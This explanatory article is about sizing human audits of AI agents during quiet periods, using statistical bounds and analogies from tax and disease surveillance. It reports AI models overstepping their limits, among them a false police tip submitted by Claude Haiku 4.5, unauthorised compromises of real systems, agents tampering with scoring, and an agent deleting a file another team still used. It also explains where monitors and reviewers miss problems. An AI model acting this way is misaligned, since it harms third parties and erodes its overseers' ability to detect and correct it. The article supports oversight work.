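# Keeping up human audits of AI agents through long periods without incidents

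## Human auditing of AI agents and what a quiet period is

Human auditing of AI agents means that people examine part of the agents' work to find serious problems. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or filling in forms on websites. Organisations that run many agents cannot have a person check every task, so automated systems do most of the checking and people review a small share. After months without trouble, this human review starts to look like wasted money, and organisations tend to cut it. Whether they should depends on why those months were quiet.

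### How organisations check agents' work

Each check covers one session, which is a recorded piece of work by an agent. A monitor, an automated system that is often another AI model, reads the record and flags whatever looks suspicious. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how this works at leading AI companies that use agents for their own research and engineering. The monitors there review transcripts after the agent has acted. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. This is called offline monitoring, and it can lead to repairs and better safeguards but happens too late to stop the action itself.

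Other checks run while the agent is still working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts its input into categories) that monitors for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, who then has to work out what happened.

That last step is the hard one to scale. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents handle new clients. If the monitor flags a possible compliance violation, a reviewer must decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes both knowledge of banking and practice in sorting alerts. Computing overhead has been easier to reduce. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the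 overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and keeping the heavier analysis for the small part that looked risky. Human review follows the same logic at the next stage, where the resource to save is reviewers' time.

Here, an audit means a person checking one session for serious problems. Flagged audits cover sessions that the monitor marked as suspicious, and random audits cover sessions drawn at random from the rest. Flagged audits are much more likely to find a problem because the monitor has already done some sorting. But they give no information about unflagged sessions, so if the monitor misses a whole class of problem, flagged audits will never include an example of it. Random audits are meant to catch such problems, though most of them will find nothing even when something is wrong.

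A control protocol is a set procedure for limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were untrustworthy, usually through automated monitoring and some human review. In such protocols, the audit budget, meaning the reviewer time available for audits in a given period, is usually fixed. In a real organisation, however, it is part of a spending plan that a manager can change every quarter.

### An example deployment

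A single fictional deployment will serve for all the calculations that follow. Its numbers are invented, and describe no actual company.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Sessions per week | 20,000 |
| Audits per week | 200 |
| Flagged audits per week | 120 |
| Random audits per week | 80 |
| Time per audit | 30 minutes |
| Audit budget per week | 100 reviewer-hours |
| Hit rate | 70% |

The hit rate is the probability that a reviewer notices a serious problem in a session that contains one. At a hit rate of 70%, reviewers miss three in ten of the serious problems in the sessions they review.

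The budget covers two and a half full-time reviewers on a 40-hour week. Auditing every session would take 10,000 reviewer-hours a week, or 250 people. Reviewers examine 1% of all sessions and roughly 1 in 250 of the unflagged ones. If the monitor doesn't flag a session with a serious problem, random auditing has about a 0.3% chance of both selecting that session and revealing the problem.

### What can lie behind a quiet period

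A finding is a serious problem that an audit confirms. A quiet period is a stretch of time with no findings and no known incidents. "Known" matters in that definition, because an incident can be months old before anyone in the organisation hears of it. Seen from outside, the following states all look the same:

- The agents cause no serious problems.
- Serious problems occur, but the monitor misses them and the random audits happen to fall on other sessions.
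- Serious problems occur in sessions that people audit, and the reviewers miss them.
- Serious problems occur in work that nobody has looked at, whether by monitor or by eye.
- The agents are capable of causing a serious problem, but only in rare circumstances that have not yet come up.

More than one of these can be true at once. An organisation might have a reliable monitor for its coding agents, no monitor for its customer-service agents, and tired reviewers for both.

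### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows how long a problem can go unnoticed while no incidents are on record. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then performed them. On 18 July, one run reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form with an invented sighting, writing that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page gave no description of a perpetrator.

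Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police had not known of it until then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then checked the site's tip records and found the message, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

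Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with other unintended actions, such as exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and describes the real-world impact of all the cases identified so far as "minimal". The timing matters more for an audit budget. For ten weeks neither the company nor the police knew of any false tip. Whether a monitor or reviewer had passed over the session in that time or neither had examined it, the list of known incidents would have been the same as if the model had left the form alone.

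The example deployment would go through more than 200,000 sessions and about 2,000 audits in ten weeks. If delays that long are at all common, the most recent ten weeks of any quiet record are provisional, because incidents from those weeks may not have surfaced yet. Delays vary a great deal. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a case from March 2026 in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data, and detection took two hours. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection, which would help outsiders judge how much of a quiet record to treat as provisional.

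The case also depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted by ABC News. That gap could do little damage until a random draw brought up a page where an idle submission amounts to a false report to the police. Another organisation could run agents under the same instructions for a year, on pages with harmless forms, without an incident.

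Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic therefore needs evidence that the monitoring works before it restores access, and a further stretch without incidents would not be enough.

### How the same quiet arises in different ways

The simplest of these states is work that nobody has looked at. It is easy to overlook because an organisation may believe that its checks cover everything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched roughly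 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search, done quickly and with the help of an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across these in August while assembling material to share with METR, an outside evaluation group, and the set contained a fourth incident, dating from January.

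The January incident was in the company's own files for those months. The July search never reached it, so no reviewer had misjudged it. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It gives much stronger grounds for confidence than the July search did, at least for the kind of problem it was built to find. It offers little evidence about problems that leave no sign of internet access.

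A quiet period can also occur when a monitor reads every session but misses some problems. In the example deployment, suppose 20 sessions a week contain a serious problem of a kind the monitor never flags. The 80 random audits would find one about every 18 weeks on average. In that time there would be about 360 such sessions, and the organisation would have four quiet months.

Companies try to measure this weakness with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that an untrustworthy agent might take. They run the monitor over these transcripts and count how many it flags. GovAI finds that the published results give outsiders too little information to judge the monitors. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a flagged transcript still has to get through later filters before a person sees it, and the company does not report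 how many do. The flag rate is therefore an upper limit on the share that reaches a reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees catch only the obvious cases. The same result would appear if employees and the monitor both missed the same harmful actions, and then neither flagged nor random audits would end the quiet period.

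Reviewers can miss problems that the monitor has correctly flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts in security operations centres, who sort through automated warnings of computer intrusions. These analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals; 71% of the professionals in such centres experience burnout. The 70% hit rate in the example deployment may therefore be too high for a team with many alerts to review. The rate is also unlikely to hold steady, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a long quiet period can make reviewers less able to detect whether problems are still occurring.

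Some problems appear only in particular circumstances. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner. The models were instructed to attack a target and were falsely told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to conduct a cyberattack. That is reasonable, and if it is right, a quiet record from ordinary use is accurate for that use but is almost no evidence of what the same model does in an attack exercise. It can be hard to define the rare circumstances, though. When Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. The behaviour evidently didn't depend on the false belief about the simulation, at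 least in that transcript.

Finally, the quiet may be genuine: agents may work for months without a serious problem, leaving audits with nothing to find. But that record applies only to those agents and the work they were doing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, for instance by editing files or executing financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A clean record from the start of that period comes from agents with fewer ways to do damage than later ones.

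### The question for an audit budget

The best use of the audit budget depends on which of these states the organisation is in. Suppose the example organisation halves all its audits and saves 50 reviewer-hours a week. If the agents cause no serious problems, it loses nothing. If the monitor is missing 20 bad sessions a week, the average wait for a random audit to reveal one grows from about 18 weeks to about 36. If reviewers are missing problems in the sessions they review, the quality of audits may matter more than their number, and the saved hours might be better used for training. Work that nobody has looked at needs more coverage, and a problem that occurs only in rare circumstances may need audits that target those circumstances.

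The organisation cannot tell from the quiet alone which of these states it is in, and cutting audits makes it harder to tell. Fewer audits produce fewer findings whatever the agents are doing, so the months after a cut will tend to look like confirmation that the cut was safe. Anyone who sets or judges an audit budget therefore needs to know which of these states would justify spending less, and how to tell whether the organisation is in it.

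## What a record without findings shows

A run of clean random audits puts an upper limit on how common serious problems can plausibly be, but the limit is looser than most people expect. In the example deployment, half a year of audits without a finding is still compatible with about 40 bad sessions a week.

### The upper bound after clean audits

Let p be the share of unflagged sessions that contain a serious problem, and assume for the moment that reviewers notice every problem in the sessions they check. A session drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so n sessions drawn at random are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a fully clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

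(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. In the published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations they selected, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. The approximation is close even for short runs. After 20 clean cases it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

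Reviewers do not notice everything, however. With a hit rate of s, a random audit produces a finding with probability p × s, because the session must contain a problem and the reviewer must also notice it. Putting p × s in place of p gives the corrected bound:

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

The same correction can be far larger in other fields. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, model how health services detect polio in Nigeria. Only about 0.5% of infections cause paralysis. For the authorities to learn of an infection through a paralysed child, someone must also report the case, a clinic must collect usable samples and a laboratory must find the virus. An audit also depends on several steps, since the session record must contain the evidence and the reviewer must recognise and report it. Auditors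 can later check whether a 70% hit rate is realistic by using seeded cases, which are sessions with a known problem.

In the example deployment, 26 weeks without findings, at 80 random audits a week, add up to 2,080 clean audits. The upper bound on the share of bad sessions is then 0.14% if reviewers catch every bad session they audit, and 0.21% if they catch 70% of them. With about 20,000 sessions a week, a rate of 0.21% would mean about 41 bad sessions a week.

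| Quiet weeks | Clean random audits | Bound, perfect reviewers | Bound, 70% hit rate | Bad sessions a week at the 70% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | 0.94% | 1.34% | 268 |
| 13 | 1,040 | 0.29% | 0.41% | 82 |
| 26 | 2,080 | 0.14% | 0.21% | 41 |
| 52 | 4,160 | 0.07% | 0.10% | 21 |
| 104 | 8,320 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 10 |

Halving the upper bound on the number of bad sessions a week requires a quiet period twice as long. At 80 random audits a week, lowering it to one would take more than 20 years without a finding.

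The 95% figure means that any true rate above the bound would produce a run this clean less than one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound. A clean run would not be surprising if the true rate were somewhat below the bound. If the monitor misses 20 bad sessions a week, as in the earlier example, there is a 23% chance that 26 weeks of random audits find none of them.

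The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that regulators want companies to use the rule of three for side effects not seen in trials. This can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The organisation in the example has no reason to announce that it has 41 bad sessions a week, but it does have a reason not to announce that it has none.

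### Which audits count towards n

The formula assumes that reviewers draw sessions at random from all the unflagged ones. If they choose by convenience, even many audits may carry little information. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Suppose the reviewers save time by taking ten sessions at once from the same customer's job, and the ten are either all good or all bad. The 2,080 audits then amount to 208 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.4%, or nearly 290 bad sessions a week, even though reviewers would have ten chances to notice each problem.

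*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that additional failure-free runs of a program can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in it. This can happen when the assessor cannot rule out that the runs depend on each other, and reasons from the least favourable beliefs that fit the evidence. If each run largely repeats the one before it, a long streak without failures is likely whatever the failure rate.

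Reviewers' misses can also depend on one another, and random sampling does not prevent this. A hit rate of 70% might mean that reviewers catch seven in ten problems of every kind, or that they catch every problem of some kinds and none of the others. In the second case, the 2,080 clean audits provide no evidence about the kinds that reviewers cannot recognise.

Clean flagged audits can't simply be added to n, because flagged sessions are not a random sample of all sessions. Over 26 weeks the example organisation also carries out 3,120 flagged audits. Adding these would bring the total to 5,200 and the bound down to 0.08%, or about 16 bad sessions a week instead of 41. But if the monitor flags only the 120 sessions a week that people audit, then 3,120 clean flagged audits bound the problem rate only among those 120. At a 70% hit rate, that bound is less than one bad session a week. The uncertainty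 about the other 19,880 sessions stays the same.

Software engineers know this as the difference between testing to find faults and testing to measure reliability. Zhao explains that tests meant to find faults favour hard or suspicious cases, so their results do not by themselves show how often a system fails in ordinary use. Testers can correct for this by reweighting the results if they know how much more often each sort of case appears in the test than in use. Auditors can do the same by calculating separate failure rates for flagged and unflagged sessions and weighting each by its share of the week's work. The rate for unflagged sessions is still based on 80 audits a week.

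### Combining audits with what was known before

The rule of three uses only the audit results. An organisation usually knows more, for instance how often the previous version of its agents caused trouble. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. It starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each possible rate is before the audits, and updates it with the audit results to get a posterior.

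The usual prior for a rate is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Roughly, Beta(a, b) represents what one would know after seeing a + b sessions, of which a were bad. After n audits with r findings, it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), so after n clean audits it becomes Beta(a, b + n), with a mean of a/(a + b + n). When p is small, a hit rate of s has nearly the same effect as replacing n with n × s. The 2,080 audits at 70% therefore count as 1,456 perfect ones.

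Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, gives a 95% bound of 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. They also show that the result is very sensitive to the choice of prior. The table shows the results of applying four priors to the same 26 quiet weeks.

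| Prior | What it stands for | Bad sessions a week, mean | Bad sessions a week, 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate equally plausible | 14 | 41 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Another standard "no knowledge" prior, with more weight near 0 and 100% | 7 | 26 |
| Beta(1, 999) | One problem in 1,000 earlier sessions | 8 | 24 |
| Beta(5, 995) | Five problems in 1,000 earlier sessions | 41 | 74 |

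The first two priors are both meant to be uninformative, yet one gives twice the mean of the other. Normally such differences become negligible as data accumulate. With no findings they persist, because the data cannot show where the rate lies between zero and the bound.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should use prior knowledge when estimating the rate of an event they have not yet observed. In their example, 167 patients had received a new contrast agent for X-ray images without a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior built around that figure lowers the bound to 0.11%. They also warn against using a cautious bound as if it were the expected rate. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given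 about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, lower than the 5.3% obtained with the posterior mean.

For an audit budget, the mean is the right figure for expected harm and the bound for harm that nobody has yet ruled out. Prior knowledge is harder to use here than in medicine, because a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody has measured, whereas a new contrast agent resembles the old one in known ways. Also, a manager who wants to save reviewer-hours can always find a prior that supports the saving. Writing the prior down before the quiet period begins removes much of that freedom, and repeating the calculation with a less favourable prior shows how much the result depends on that choice.

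### The belief that the agents never do it

A Beta prior treats a rate of exactly zero as impossible, however close to zero the rate may be. Many people in an organisation believe something different: that these agents simply do not do this sort of thing. To represent this belief, the prior can put a weight w on a rate of exactly zero and spread the rest over other rates. Let L be the probability of a clean record if the agents do sometimes cause problems. After the clean record, the probability of "never" is

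w / (w + (1 − w) × L)

What a clean record shows depends on L, which depends on how often the agents would cause problems if they caused any. The figures below again use 2,080 clean audits and a 70% hit rate.

| If the agents do cause problems, how often? | L | "Never", starting at 50% | "Never", starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 100%, all equally plausible | 0.07% | 99.9% | 99% |
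| Around 1 session in 1,000, or Beta(1, 999) | 41% | 71% | 21% |
| 1 session in 10,000, or two a week | 86% | 54% | 11% |

The top row appears to nearly prove that the agents are safe because it assumes that agents with any fault could well misbehave in half their sessions, which no one who had deployed them would believe. If the alternative is a more realistic two bad sessions a week, half a year of clean audits raises the probability that the agents never misbehave from 50% to 54%.

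Public health officials meet the same difficulty when they want to declare a country free of a disease. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, started from a 50% probability that Australia was free of polio and updated it over five years of surveillance that found no polio. The probability rose to 96.9% when the alternative was that one person in 100,000 carried the virus, but only to 56.5% when the alternative was one in a million.

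Assuming too high a detection rate can create false confidence, as Nigeria's polio record shows. No one detected type 1 wild polio there for nearly two years from July 2014. Nightingale and colleagues recount that a study with data up to March 2015 estimated an 84% probability that the virus had been eliminated, and a more than 99% probability that surveillance would detect any remaining virus by the end of 2015. Surveillance found no cases in the rest of 2015, but in July 2016 the virus appeared in eight people, all in the state of Borno. Nightingale and colleagues' own model, which allows detection to vary between districts and months, gives an 85% probability that the virus is gone after 23 months without a detected case. The virus's return is not very surprising if it had a 15% chance, but it is a good reason to doubt a model that put the chance below 1%.

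Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software, is one way to avoid choosing the alternative. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to robots when an assessor can state only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the robot will never fail catastrophically in a given state. The method considers every prior that fits the stated belief and uses the least favourable result.

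Suppose the example organisation will say only that there is a 50% chance its agents never cause a serious problem. If the question is whether "never" is true, the least favourable alternative is a rate barely above zero. A clean record is just as likely at that rate, so confidence remains at 50% however long the record stays clean. If the question is whether the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the least favourable alternative is a rate just above that, and 2,080 clean audits raise confidence to at least 81%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which studies the case of self-driving cars without fatal accidents, notes that no single prior is the worst for every question, and that using the worst case for one question to answer another can give optimistic results. A budget can reasonably be based on the claim that fewer than 20 sessions a week are bad, but not on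 the claim that none ever are, because random audits hardly test it.

### When old audits stop counting

All these calculations treat p as fixed throughout the quiet period. That assumption fails most obviously when a new model is introduced. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on AI models. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with a task's scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

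Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates from 0.8% of test runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differed among models from the same developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. These rates come from test scenarios, so rates in ordinary work may well differ. The estimates are also rough, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the rate varied almost eighty-fold across models on the same tests, so clean audits of one model are weak evidence about another.

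New tools and tasks can change the rate even when the model stays the same. Zhao counts an AI service's instructions, filters and retrieved sources among the parts of the system being assessed. In one evaluation Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so its measured reliability depended heavily on the assumed share of each. If a tenth of the example deployment's sessions move to a new kind of task, only about 8 of the 80 weekly random audits will fall on it. After four clean weeks, the bound for that task is about 13%, or more than 250 of its 2,000 weekly sessions, regardless of the results on other tasks.

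Counting old audits in full after such a change also slows the organisation's learning. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) explains that the more data an assessor carries over from an old system, the more slowly the estimate approaches the new system's true failure rate. Suppose the example organisation adopts a new model with a problem rate of 1%, keeps the 2,080 clean audits in its calculation and starts from Beta(1, 1). After ten more weeks and six findings, its estimate is 0.35%. If it had left out the old audits, its estimate would have been 1.25%, much closer to the true rate. This is one reason to raise the audit rate after a change of model, when old evidence has lost its value and new evidence is scarce.

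Discarding all earlier evidence at each change may be too harsh, since a small update to a model's instructions could leave its behaviour almost unchanged. Some researchers carry evidence over under explicit assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, mention methods that use a self-driving car's record from before a change, assuming the change was an improvement. Their own results show that when records have too little detail, such as logs that count failures without recording their type, even cautious use of them can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. An audit log should therefore record the model version, tools and type of task for each session, or nobody will be able to tell later which audits still apply.

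For gradual or unnoticed change, disease surveillance has a simple way to discount old evidence. Let F be the probability that the problem is absent. Before each new period, the analyst lowers F to allow for the chance c that the problem has arrived since the last one:

F before the audits = F after the last audits × (1 − c)

A clean period then raises F again by Bayes' rule. Watkins and colleagues put the monthly chance of polio reaching Australia at 1 in 360, based on one known importation in 30 years. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a study of a sheep and goat virus in Georgia and Armenia, used yearly chances of 1% and 5% because it lacked a full risk assessment.

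In the example deployment, if a fault makes 1 session in 1,000 bad, a week of 80 random audits has about a 5.4% chance of revealing it. Suppose F, the probability that the fault is absent, starts at 50%. Without discounting for the chance that a new fault appears, F reaches 81% after 26 clean weeks, 95% after a year and 99.7% after two years. If some change to the agents or their work has a 1% chance each week of introducing the fault, discounting for that chance lowers those figures to 69%, 78% and 82%. F then stays at about 82%, because each week's chance of a new fault cancels what the week's audits add. Halving the random audits lowers this ceiling to about 64%.

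The 1% is a guess, and an organisation that changes models every few months may need a higher figure. But with any figure above zero, confidence built up during a quiet period won't last once the organisation cuts its audits. Its long-run confidence depends on how much it keeps auditing.

### Problems that happen once

A bound on a rate is useful for problems that recur. Suppose instead that exactly one session in a million is bad, and that reviewers audit 2,080 of the million at random. The chance that they draw the bad session is about 0.21%. At a 70% hit rate, the chance that they draw it and notice the problem is about 0.15%. The audits would almost certainly find nothing, and the true rate would be far below any bound the reviewers could set. To have a 50% chance of finding the bad session, they would have to audit about 71% of all sessions.

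Some faults are so rare that one organisation may never see them in its own record. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that causes a failure only once every 5,000 years on average. People can observe such faults only because a product runs in many places at once. Agents built on the same model also run in many organisations, so an incident at another company may be better evidence about a rare problem than years of clean audits at one's own.

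How much this matters depends on the harm a single session can do. If the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon, one bad session in a million is a good result. If an agent can move large sums of money or delete the only copy of a database, the organisation needs protection that applies to every session, such as a monitor that can block harmful actions or a limit on the agent's permissions.

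## Dividing the audit budget and setting its minimum

The example deployment uses an assumed split of 60% of audits for flagged sessions and 40% for random ones. It sets aside no extra audits for unflagged sessions in which the agent did something costly or hard to undo. The right share for each of these three groups depends on what the audits can find and how long the organisation is willing to wait for a finding.

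### What each kind of audit can find

Audits of flagged sessions show which flags are real problems and which are false alarms. Only random audits can be used to estimate how much the monitor misses. High-stakes audits cover unflagged sessions in which the agent took actions such as making a payment or deleting records. They can reveal the same gaps in the monitor as other random audits, but much sooner in the sessions where a gap does the most harm. The organisation can choose these sessions using only a record of the agent's actions.

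Random audits produce far fewer findings per reviewer-hour than audits of flagged sessions, even when most serious problems are in unflagged sessions. Suppose one flagged session in 50 contains a serious problem, and the monitor misses another 20 bad sessions a week. At a 70% hit rate, reviewers make one finding per 71 flagged audits, or 36 reviewer-hours, compared with one per 1,430 random audits, or about 714 reviewer-hours. A manager who compares these figures will want to cut the random audits, even though the unflagged sessions contain 20 serious problems a week and the flagged ones only 2.4.

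In a quiet period, neither flagged nor random audits find anything. Random audits are then harder to defend in a budget meeting, because only flagged audits start with a specific reason to look.

### How random tax audits fared

Tax authorities have faced this choice for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) simulated different ways of choosing 600 tax returns a year to audit. The returns were from 2006 to 2014, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had already audited them as part of a random sample. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random picks, and 36.5% of the audits found nothing worth collecting, compared with 53.1%. But the estimate of average underpayment was off by about 16%. When a tenth of the audits were random, the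 error fell to about 6%, and the audits still recovered $41.3 million.

Spending a tenth of the audit budget on random audits would not be enough for the example deployment. Nearly half of the random tax audits found something, so 60 of them give a fair picture. If 20 of 20,000 agent sessions a week are bad, 60 random audits would find nothing 96% of the time.

Random audits also keep targeted audits accurate. In 1969 the IRS began to select returns with formulas built from random audits. The share of audits that changed nothing fell from over 46% to about 15% by 1992, according to *Tax Administration* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In October 1995 the IRS postponed the next round of random audits indefinitely for budget reasons. Congress, taxpayer groups and tax preparers had also objected to the cost and burden. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) notes that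 the latest measurement still relied on returns from 1988, and that the IRS was concerned that its targeting was getting worse. A monitor for AI agents can go out of date in the same way. Its developers can learn where it raises false alarms by auditing the work it flags, but they need random audits to learn what it misses.

The IRS resumed random audits with a sample of about 45,000 returns for 2001. GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that the sample fell to 14,200 for 2015 and 3,400 for 2016, which the IRS attributes to declining resources. The sample has since settled at about 4,000 returns, of which only 1,500 represent taxpayers as a whole and the other 2,500 are returns on which an audit is likely to change the tax bill a lot.

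Some of the hostility to random tax audits comes from the people audited. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, objects that even fully compliant people serve as "guinea pigs" and lose time and money. The Regulatory Review's *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance* describes how the US Federal Election Commission's random audits in the 1970s annoyed legislators, and the programme lost its funding. Auditing an agent's session burdens people outside the organisation far less, so the main remaining objection is the time it takes reviewers.

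At least one regulator has instead moved toward random selection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of firms that audit listed US companies. It chose about 20% of its inspections at random until 2019 and nearly 40% in 2021 and 2022, according to KU School of Business' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model*. The research described there found a drawback to concentrating inspections on risk: in small offices, auditors who spent more time on the clients most likely to face inspection did worse work for their other clients.

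### From a tolerable delay to an audit floor

The size of the random part should follow from how quickly the organisation wants to discover a problem that the monitor misses. Each random audit produces a finding with a probability equal to the problem rate times the hit rate. The average wait is therefore

weeks to first finding = 1 / (random audits per week × problem rate × hit rate)

If 20 of roughly 20,000 sessions a week are bad, the problem rate is 0.1%. With 80 random audits a week and a 70% hit rate, the average wait to detect the problem is 1 / (80 × 0.001 × 0.7), or about 18 weeks. Halving the audits doubles the wait. With 80 audits, auditors would find half of such problems within about 12 weeks, but one in twenty would go undetected for more than a year.

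To derive a minimum, the organisation turns the formula round:

random audits per week = 1 / (tolerable weeks × problem rate × hit rate)

The table shows the number of random audits a week at a 70% hit rate.

| Bad sessions a week | Average wait of 13 weeks | Average wait of 26 weeks | Average wait of 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 11 | 6 |
| 20 | 110 | 55 | 28 |
| 5 | 440 | 220 | 110 |

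Suppose the organisation accepts an average wait of half a year to find a fault that spoils 20 sessions a week. It then needs 55 random audits a week, which becomes its audit floor, the minimum it commits to. To be 95% sure of finding the fault within half a year, it would need three times as many, 165 a week, which is most of the present budget.

Authorities that watch for animal diseases set sample sizes similarly. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* describes a European tool that takes a chosen threshold for how common the disease may become and calculates how many animals to test. A single positive test does not show that the disease is more common than the threshold. Likewise, one finding at the audit floor is a reason to investigate, but doesn't show that there are 20 bad sessions a week.

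An organisation that doesn't know what problem rate to assume can set its minimum number of audits from the number of bad sessions it will tolerate. With 80 random audits among 20,000 sessions, each bad session has a 0.28% chance of leading to a finding. On average, about 360 bad sessions will have happened by the time of the first finding, whether they occur at 20 a week or 2 a week. With 55 audits, the figure is about 520. If the number of sessions then doubles and the number of audits stays at 55, a problem that affects a given share of sessions will take just as long to find, but twice as many bad sessions will happen in that time. The minimum for a growing deployment should therefore be set as a share of sessions as well as a number.

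Some problems spread, for instance when teams copy a faulty set of instructions from each other. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, derive how common a spreading plant disease will be when inspectors first find it. If inspectors can see an infection as soon as it occurs, the average share of plants infected at that point is the growth rate divided by the product of samples per week and hit rate. A problem that doubles every four weeks grows at about 17% a week. It would affect about 62 sessions a week when first found with 80 weekly audits, and about 124 with 40. Halving the audits delays the finding by only about four weeks, but the problem doubles in that time. For rates that change in other ways, *Relevance of Indirect Transmission for Wildlife Disease Surveillance* multiplies the probabilities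 of finding nothing in each week. One minus the result is the chance of having found the problem by the end of those weeks.

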